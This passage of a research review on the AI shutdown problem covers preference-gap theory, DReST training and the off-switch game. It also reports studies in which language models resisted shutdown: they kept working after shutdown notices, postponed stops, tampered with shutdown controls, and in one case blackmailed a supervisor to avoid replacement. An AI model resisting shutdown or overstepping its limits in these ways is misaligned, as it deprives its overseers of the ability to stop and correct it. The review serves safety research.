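If the agent gives up the 10 coins, both Thornley's rule and Petersen's forbid it from taking the 9 coins, so it has to take the longer trajectory with 5. Someone who saw only this later choice would see an agent that reliably accepts fewer coins to delay shutdown. Over many runs of the whole sequence, however, the agent sometimes shuts down early with 10 coins and sometimes late with 5.

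Petersen thinks the range of plans the agent is willing to follow at the start is what matters, because it allows better predictions. Suppose an agent chooses from A, B and a slightly improved A+, and picks B. We could model it as indifferent between A+ and B. But if we then offered it A+, B and an improved B+, this model would predict that it always picks B+, while an agent with a gap might well pick A+. Only the model with incomplete preferences is consistent with both choices.

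Surprises are harder for Petersen's account to handle. Suppose the agent gives up the egg for the album, believing this is its only decision, and is then unexpectedly offered the chance to pay a dollar to swap back. The natural extension of the rule makes it keep the album, even though it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Petersen calls this narrowing of choice "trammelling" and proves a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If there are no chance events and preferences are transitive, the agent's choice will remain arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

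The limit suits the shutdown problem fairly well. If each group contains the trajectories of one length, the agent can keep choosing arbitrarily among the trajectories that are best for their length. The limit excludes the choice between the egg and the album, because a large enough payment would make the agent prefer one to the other, so the options don't fall into separate groups.

Wentworth and Petersen did agree on how an agent that solved the problem would behave. It would not spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but it would spend them to get better results within either case, and this behaviour would reveal a gap in its preferences. Petersen pointed out that Thornley's proposal relies on further conditions to produce this behaviour, and had not yet worked out formally how an agent satisfying both those conditions and Dynamic Strong Maximality would behave.

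### Does competition remove gaps?

Even if preference gaps are possible in principle, developers and markets might select against them. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because systems open to exploitation will lose out. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems will behave, but he still rejects the wider argument.

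Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. An agent that can be money-pumped loses nothing unless somebody finds the weakness, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. A swindler who can't run a money pump can still lie, threaten or exploit better knowledge of the stock market. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at finance, for example, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the system represents the world in enough detail.

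Existing institutions support Bales's view. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Majority voting survives even though boards operate under fierce competition. People also seem to manage with incomplete preferences. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, rejects completeness as psychologically implausible and uses incomplete preferences to explain habits such as sticking with the status quo.

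Bales concludes that optimisation pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility but may not make them full expected utility maximisers. The push should be strongest in situations that a system often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. If an agent's preferences about when it shuts down are incomplete, the pressure to complete them would depend on whether those situations involve the timing of shutdown. For example, trading apples for oranges gives the agent no reason to rank a short trajectory against a long one.

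Bales also warns that the conclusion does not constrain behaviour unless we limit what the utility function can depend on. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can still describe it as maximising expected utility if we suppose that it values a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple at the one after. Critics who say that an agent with incomplete preferences acts "as if" they were complete therefore need to specify which outcomes the complete preferences rank.

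### Gaps in people's preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend incomplete preferences on safety grounds, but they are concerned mainly with gaps in people's preferences. They study a game in which an AI assistant learns what a person wants from the person's choices. The assistant can act, do nothing or defer to the person, who can switch it off. They prove that the assistant will always defer to a fully rational person. With a less rational person, it stays under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants.

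Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Someone who can't compare them but has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such inconsistency makes the person look irrational to an AI assistant, which weakens the assistant's reason to defer to them. They conclude that the assistant has to allow for incomplete preferences.

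They instead solve the shutdown problem by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. Such preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is always worth taking for a better one. Bales found no money pump that exploits violations of continuity, so this solution avoids the usual objection to preference gaps.

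However, Thornley's theorems do not assume continuity. An agent that gives obeying the instruction lexical priority over doing its task would still prefer that nobody gives the instruction. It therefore has a reason to stop people from giving the instruction, unless doing so also counts as disobedience.

### What training favours

Ordinary reinforcement learning does push towards completeness in one respect. Every MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice each time it reaches a given state. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, so an agent that learns such a policy has complete preferences by definition. Even if a long trajectory earns only slightly more reward than a short one, say 1.01 rather than 1.00, the only optimal policy always chooses the long one. Thornley gets around this by training agents in environments where they can't observe everything and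 the best policy is to choose at random.

Training on human comparisons has a similar effect, because the usual reward model gives every answer a single score. Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B, split evenly between B and A+ (an improved version of A), and choose A+ over A 90% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this. If there is equal data on each pair, the standard method, which converts score differences into probabilities, fits best when B's score is halfway between those of A and A+. It then predicts that people choose A+ over B 64% of the time and A+ over A only 76% of the time. A model trained on these scores learns to prefer A+ to B, although the people who supplied the data didn't.

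These pressures apply to the choices that come up in training. We can't conclude from them that a model will form complete preferences over other choices, or that it will reason about money pumps and decide to complete its preferences.

Variation in a language model's choices isn't enough to show that its preferences are incomplete. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even a model with complete preferences can choose inconsistently. The table shows how often two hypothetical agents might choose the first option in each pair. One has complete but noisy preferences and values A and B equally. The other has a gap between B and both versions of A.

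| Choice | Noisy agent with complete preferences | Agent with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ or B | 73% | 50% |
| A+ or A | 73% | Close to 100% |

Researchers could repeat this test on checkpoints from a single training run. If the rate of choosing A+ over B moved away from 50% without training having rewarded either option over the other, that would be evidence that training was removing the gap. Researchers could also offer the trades in the money pump. An agent that tosses a coin at each offer would sometimes end up with A−, while one that follows Thornley's rule never would. An agent with complete preferences would also avoid A−, so researchers would need to offer the original choices again, separately, to check whether the gap remained.

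Records of a model's ordinary use would be much less informative than tests in which researchers set the options. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that when researchers can't control which options people choose from, it is computationally hard to test whether the choices fit an incomplete preference. With an AI system, researchers can set the options and vary how much one of them is improved. To test preferences about shutdown, they would have to include very large improvements as well as small ones.

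## Can agents be built that break the theorems' conditions, and at what cost?

Designers have two ways around the shutdown theorems. They can build an agent with gaps in its preferences, or rely on the agent's concern for what people want, which may change its choice once someone asks it to shut down. Thornley has concentrated on the first approach and has a method for training agents to have these gaps. Thorstad thinks this approach makes agents perform much worse, and questions whether an agent with some concern for human wishes would need it.

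### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. POST has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

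Suppose a POST agent makes money for its user. If two trajectories both last two steps, it prefers the one that earns $3 to the one that earns $2. But if it can earn $2 over two steps or $1,000 over three, it chooses at random. No amount of money would make it prefer the longer trajectory.

POST doesn't specify which trajectories of the same length an agent prefers. Thornley therefore treats it as a backstop for agents that turn out to have the wrong goals, such as one that wants only paperclips.

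Deciding at random whether to resist shutdown could be dangerous, but Thornley argues that a deployed POST agent need not do so, because it never faces a choice between known lengths. It can't be certain when someone will press the button, so every action leaves some chance of every length. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of shutdown at the first step and a 99% chance at the second, while allowing shutdown reverses the figures. A competent agent keeps all these probabilities above zero, because ordinary updating on evidence can't raise a probability of exactly zero. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give some chance to the same set of lengths. Resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries, so a POST agent can prefer one to the other.

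### From POST to ignoring the odds

Thornley's proof starts from POST and adds conditions that a competent agent would plausibly meet.

1. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This follows from POST, Negative Dominance, a ban on circular preferences and a condition against arbitrary ones. Roughly, the last condition says that an agent with any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap must also have one in the clearest cases, where one lottery very probably gives a better trajectory and never gives a worse one. Thornley constructs a series of such cases that goes round in a circle.
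2. If an agent has no preference among several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Imagine an ice cream shop that picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the assistant to bias the wheel.
3. Together these imply Neutrality, which means that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. If one action does at least as well as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it.

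In Thornley's example, a paperclip-maker can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources resisting it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the actions separately at each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, and allows it. Thornley expects nearly all resistance to be worse at every length, because it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

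Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the money-making agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. It requires the agent to maximise expected utility among lotteries of any single length, and it puts the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. With transitivity and a weak form of independence, the agent then ranks each action X by

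sum over lengths l of u_l(X_l)

where X_l is what the action yields if the trajectory has length l, and u_l is its utility. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would use

sum over lengths l of Pr(l | X) × u_l(X_l)

The only difference is the probability of each length. Taking the $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It may know how its actions affect the time of shutdown, but it doesn't use this knowledge to rank its options. Developers can also set the scales so that the agent acts as though each length had a fixed probability they choose.

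A Neutrality+ agent has complete preferences over the choices it will face in deployment, since those are all between same-length lotteries. Gaps elsewhere in its preferences matter because of how they shape these preferences during training.

The second step is the bridging assumption here, and Thornley expects training to teach it. Suppose a robot is willing to fetch either of two identical cups of coffee, but bribes the barista to hand it the one on the right. The bribe wastes the user's money, so training should remove the habit. That is plausible for bribes, but experiments are needed to find out whether it extends to shutdown.

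### Where a neutral agent might still resist

A paperclip-maker might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Neutrality doesn't rule this out, because no other site would serve the agent's goal better. Thornley suggests installing several separate ways to shut it down, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

A harder case arises when surviving would tell the agent something about its own abilities. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Thornley adds that surviving after hardly trying would be even better news:

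| Action | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist with many resources | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 10.01% | 0 | 11 |

If each paperclip counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ gives these actions scores of 4, 10 and 11. The agent resists, but in a way that almost never works. This is reassuring as long as effective resistance takes more resources than ineffective resistance. An agent that found an effective method that took few resources would have no reason to avoid it in a case like this.

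Neutral agents can also manage the news, as the agents of Soares and colleagues do. In Thornley's version, the agent expects to earn more if a coin lands tails, and it can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown only in that case. The agent builds the robot if doing so is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley also expects a neutral agent to make such arrangements openly, because hiding them takes resources and a neutral agent won't spend resources to make early shutdown less likely.

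### Rewarding random choice

To instil POST, training has to reward an agent for varying the length of its trajectories. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, do this with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game for many rounds, and a length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

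λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two rounds and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Its reward is 1 in the first round. In the second, its reward is 0.95 if it repeats its earlier length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent would do best to switch, but it can't remember the first round or tell which round it is in, so it has to use the same probabilities both times. It is most likely to switch if it chooses each length half the time. Its expected total reward is then 2.00, compared with 1.95 if it always chooses the same length.

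The researchers prove that whenever there is more than one round, any policy that maximises expected DReST reward also gets the highest possible score on two measures:

Neutrality score = −(sum over lengths l of Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l))

Usefulness score = sum over lengths l of Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

The Neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, so it tests POST rather than the Neutrality condition in the proof. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split, 0.81 for a 75–25 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. A Usefulness score of 1 means the agent collects as much as it can for whichever length it chooses.

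In the main experiment, the agent moves around a small grid for four steps, or eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They used a simple method that stores separate action probabilities for each situation.

| Reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
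|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and, either way, took the best coin for the length they had chosen. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

Dividing by m requires knowing the most an agent could achieve. This is easy to work out in a grid, but a developer usually won't know it in the wider world. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the division, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 means a split of about 89–11 between the two lengths, so these agents still chose at random but could strongly favour one length.

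### Larger agents and language models

The first agents played in the grids where they had trained. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks for 100 million steps and tested them in new grids. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, with five runs of each.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
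| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents had higher Usefulness scores than the DReST agents in the training grids but lower ones in the new grids. The researchers suspect that having to act randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting too closely to the training grids. Usefulness compares each agent only with the best it could have done at its chosen length, so the DReST agents didn't necessarily collect more coins overall in the new grids.

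Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice versions of the game. In 1,000 test questions, the DReST model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. The same model trained with the ordinary reward chose the best long option every time. They then gave both versions 100 prompts in which the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would weaken human oversight. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so we can't tell from this result whether the model had learned to avoid such influence or had only become more random.

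*Towards shutdownable agents*, the team's later write-up, describes a better test on two larger models. The 2,048 training prompts each offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths, with no chance involved. In each of the 500 test prompts, which did involve chance, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible length. This trade raised its expected score, so an expected-score maximiser would accept it and a neutral agent would not.

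| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after DReST | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Extra randomness would have moved both averages towards 50%. Qwen's average went past 50% and Llama's moved further away from it, so the training seems to have produced some real reluctance to give up score to influence shutdown. In control tests, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for each length, and was close to indifferent when the score stayed the same. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown improved its score for each length, so it had learned a broader aversion than the theory predicts.

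This is the most direct evidence so far that POST leads to Neutrality in a trained model. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, while the proposal is meant for capable agents that work on long tasks and can find their own ways to resist shutdown.

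### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score doesn't capture a loss of performance. Someone might argue against paying taxes by saying that they'd rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad thinks an agent makes a similar mistake if it does its best for each length without considering that it could choose a better length.

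If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields c, an agent that splits evenly between them expects (1 + c)/2 coins, while an agent that always chooses the long run gets c. With c = 100, that is 50.5 coins against 100, a loss of 49.5. Both agents have a perfect Usefulness score. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit as c grows, although with two lengths and an even split it stays below half of what the other agent earns.

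Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They chose it because scoring agents by total coins would reward a preference for longer trajectories, which they want to avoid.

Thornley's 2025 paper contains a partial answer. The even split occurs when the agent knows exactly how long each option will last, as it does in training. In deployment, a Neutrality+ agent would behave like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die, but who still saves money and makes plans. The agent can also protect itself from other kinds of harm, because POST concerns only shutdown by a specific signal. A rubbish-collecting robot hit by a car would lose utility without its trajectory getting any shorter, so it has a reason to wait for the road to clear.

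This answers the calculation with coins, but a cost remains. The agent won't give up anything to run for longer, even when its user would want it to. That may not matter much when people control the button, since they can leave a productive agent on. Thornley's own example of recklessness is more serious:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | User's gain if early | User's gain if late | Expected gain |
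|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | 99% | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing earns a dollar more for each length, so a neutral agent steals, even though this leaves its user $97 worse off on average. Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law. They could correct other faults the same way, so they would need to get only POST right the first time. This works if people notice the bad behaviour and can repair the damage, as they usually can with a small theft. The reply is weaker if the agent's first reckless act is a disaster.

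### Agents that create successors

A neutral agent might build or hire other agents to help it, and those agents might resist shutdown. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers accepts that POST alone does not rule this out. A POST agent will create another agent if doing so looks good enough for every possible trajectory length.

Thornley offers some reasons for optimism. The easiest way for an AI system to create a helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then have the problem of getting it to do what the agent wants. People could watch for such training more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. Since a neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, it also has little reason to hide what it is doing.

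The argument about copies is weaker if the agent can use models that other people have already trained, because it could give part of its work to a model that nobody had trained to satisfy POST. An agent that cares about what happens after its own shutdown, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the end, would also benefit from a helper that kept working, however long the agent's own trajectory was. POST would stop this agent from spending resources to protect itself, but not from spending them to protect the helper.

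### The off-switch game

Another approach relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then decides whether to let it go ahead. If the person stops it, the robot treats this as evidence that the action would have been bad.

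Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the person always knows whether the action is good or bad, they will stop it only when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision is useful to it.

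People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is less than 1/3. The limit gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident in its own judgement:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Robot defers if the person's error rate is below |
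|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

The robot relies on its own estimate of the person's error rate. If it wrongly thinks that people are unreliable, or is overconfident, it will act without asking. A very capable robot may also be right that it makes fewer mistakes than the person, and would then have less reason to defer.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an AI agent might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects free information to make its decisions worse, but agents with other decision rules can prefer not to know. If the person is faultless, deferring is at least as good as acting in both cases in the example, so even such an agent would have a reason to defer. It might lack that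 reason if the person's decision is only partly reliable. Neth's second reason is that even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

Thornley and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. The robot defers because its goal is to do what is best for its user, and giving an agent that goal seems to require solving the alignment problem. An agent whose goal was to make paperclips would also learn from its user's decision that the user disliked the plan, but it would have no reason to defer.

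### When a person asks the agent to stop

Thorstad points out that nobody has asked the agent in Thornley's First Theorem to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask it to, and argues that a request changes both the agent's beliefs and its preferences.

The change in beliefs works as it does in the off-switch game. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it values at −500, and is otherwise worth 10. Shutting down is worth 0. The expected value of carrying on is 4.9, so the agent prefers to stay on. Now suppose that people would ask it to stop in 90% of the catastrophic cases and 2% of the harmless ones. After a request, the probability of catastrophe rises to

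(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

and the value of carrying on falls to about −149. The agent can be entirely indifferent to tampering as such and still want to shut down. An agent that didn't count the catastrophe as a loss would value carrying on at 10 before and after the request.

After a request, tampering also means defying the person who made it. An agent that cares about human wishes is then no longer indifferent to tampering, so the theorem's condition no longer holds.

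Thornley sees other problems with training such an aversion besides the difficulty of checking for it. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or reward the right behaviour and still get an agent that has learned the wrong lesson. The agent might also start working against them during training. These problems are worse for complicated conditions, and this one is complicated because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent is resisting if it stays on by manipulating its user, but not if it stays on because it has pleased its user. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil because trajectory length is much easier to measure and reward. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

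Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley's claim that agents won't always do what we want doesn't establish that they would be willing to do this. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

The disagreement is therefore about how bad a failure of alignment is likely to be. If failures leave an agent with some concern for people, a clear and urgent request may be enough. POST is meant for agents without that concern, and its drawbacks are easier to justify if such agents are a real possibility. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Even a weak and patchy aversion to tampering gives an agent some reason not to tamper, and a neutral agent won't act against that aversion just to delay its shutdown.

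## Does the behaviour of trained language models bear out the theorems?

Several research groups have tested whether language models let people stop them. Some models resist, and a few have done so in nearly every run of a test. One possible reason, based on the theorems, is that shutdown would prevent outcomes the agent prefers. But a model might also resist because its instructions conflict, because it has a habit of finishing tasks, or because it is imitating stories about machines that want to survive. We can't tell from the rate of resistance alone which of these is the cause.

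### A task interrupted by a shutdown notice

The best-known test comes from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which Thorstad examines in detail. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they showed the model a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

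Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when it was also told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

These figures are for instructions in the user's message. Developers usually train models to give more weight to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, so moving the instruction there should have reduced resistance. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that it increased resistance. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates of up to 97% under an explicit instruction not to interfere.

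Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro but measured compliance more strictly, counting the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away. It did so in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown and 84% when told to allow it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and told the model to keep asking for problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

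The researchers then told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have triggered any desire to survive. All three still complied with the shutdown request every time. They also complied every time the request came after they had finished the problems, even though a model that valued survival for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist then.

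These results are still compatible with instrumental reasoning. A model with the goal of finishing the problems has a reason to avoid shutdown until it has finished, and no such reason afterwards. Thorstad accepts that Thornley's First Theorem may describe the models in the original test well, since nobody had told them to put shutdown first.

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, one reader argued that the models probably do work out that avoiding shutdown is useful, but that explicit instructions currently have more influence on their behaviour. One of the researchers replied that the task in the prompt was enough to explain the behaviour, and that developers could control a goal that came from the prompt by adding a constraint there. The researcher considered a goal acquired in training more dangerous, because the model would carry it into every conversation. The reader thought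 this difference mattered less, since a model that worked out afresh in each conversation that it should stay on would pose much the same risk. Both positions fit the data, because the experiment varied the instructions but never tested for a goal from training.

### Threats of replacement

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

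In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for self-preservation from this and one other study as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They point out that in these scenarios the model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing harm, and that models sometimes justified the harmful act by citing the company's interests. The models may also have been playing a role or following what they took to be their instructions.

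The design resembles the choice in Thornley's First Theorem, where an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or interfere with it. But a story with an imminent shutdown and a compromising secret also suggests what a character would do next, so a model could produce the same response by continuing the story.

Language models can learn to argue for staying on by imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers that defend a model's continued operation, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. In later conversations about shutdown and replacement, these models argued for keeping themselves running, although nobody had rewarded them for surviving. This doesn't tell us how much of ordinary models' behaviour comes from similar text in their training data.

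*Existential Indifference* describes a role-swap test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model has to decide on a software upgrade, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as its proposed replacement. If the model invents costs of switching only when it would be the one replaced, ambiguous instructions are an unlikely explanation. Imitation remains possible, because a fictional employee defending a job might do the same.

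### Stopping agents during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested newer models in less dramatic settings. They inserted a request to stop into the record of a coding task and observed how the agent responded. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. They ran 63,000 trials with seven models, using tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, as well as recorded sessions of real developers working with coding agents. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

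The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In another test, they planted a request to stop in data the agent read during its task, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
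| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance of Anthropic's Fable 5 was probably caution about forged messages, because it also ignored nearly all the planted requests and always stopped when it could verify who was asking. Without the check, it looks much more resistant than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

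Distrust doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the agent had confirmed the signature, and these made up a little under 1% of all trials there. Agents that gave a reason for continuing usually said they doubted the request, put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a reason to work faster. In almost a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing shutdown. The reasons agents gave may not be the real causes, but Biyani and colleagues don't list wanting to survive as a separate reason.

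### Does avoidance depend on whether it is useful?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to testing the mechanism. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown or maintenance controls, and others used money or computing resources assigned to someone else. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it helped with the task, and whether the official procedure could succeed. Each condition had 210 runs.

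| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Forbidden and useful, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

With permission held fixed, models took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. A tendency to imitate stories about rogue machines wouldn't obviously produce this difference. It might well have made models respond to the existential language, but that language had no such effect. The records of individual runs also suggest that models used shortcuts to get the task done. A review confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut for the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first.

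Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of this behaviour across all conditions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the official procedure for covering a budget shortfall failed, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that usefulness partly causes the behaviour, but that their results do not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Their experiment shows only that models respond to what is useful for their immediate task.

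Models can also follow the general argument when asked. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gave eight models an abstract description of an agent with a fixed goal that takes time to achieve. People can override the agent, and doing so does not benefit the goal. In 60 of 79 answers in the main experiment, the models concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Clark notes that this shows nothing about what any deployed system wants.

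### Changing the goal and nothing else

A direct test of the theorems would keep the environment fixed and change only the goal. Suppose a language model controls the robot that is one step from Off, A and B. The researcher tells the model how many points each end state is worth and tries all six ways of assigning 3, 2 and 1 points. A model that pursues the goal it is given will avoid Off in four of the six, as the optimal robot does. With ten end states and ten different scores, it will avoid Off in 90% of the assignments.

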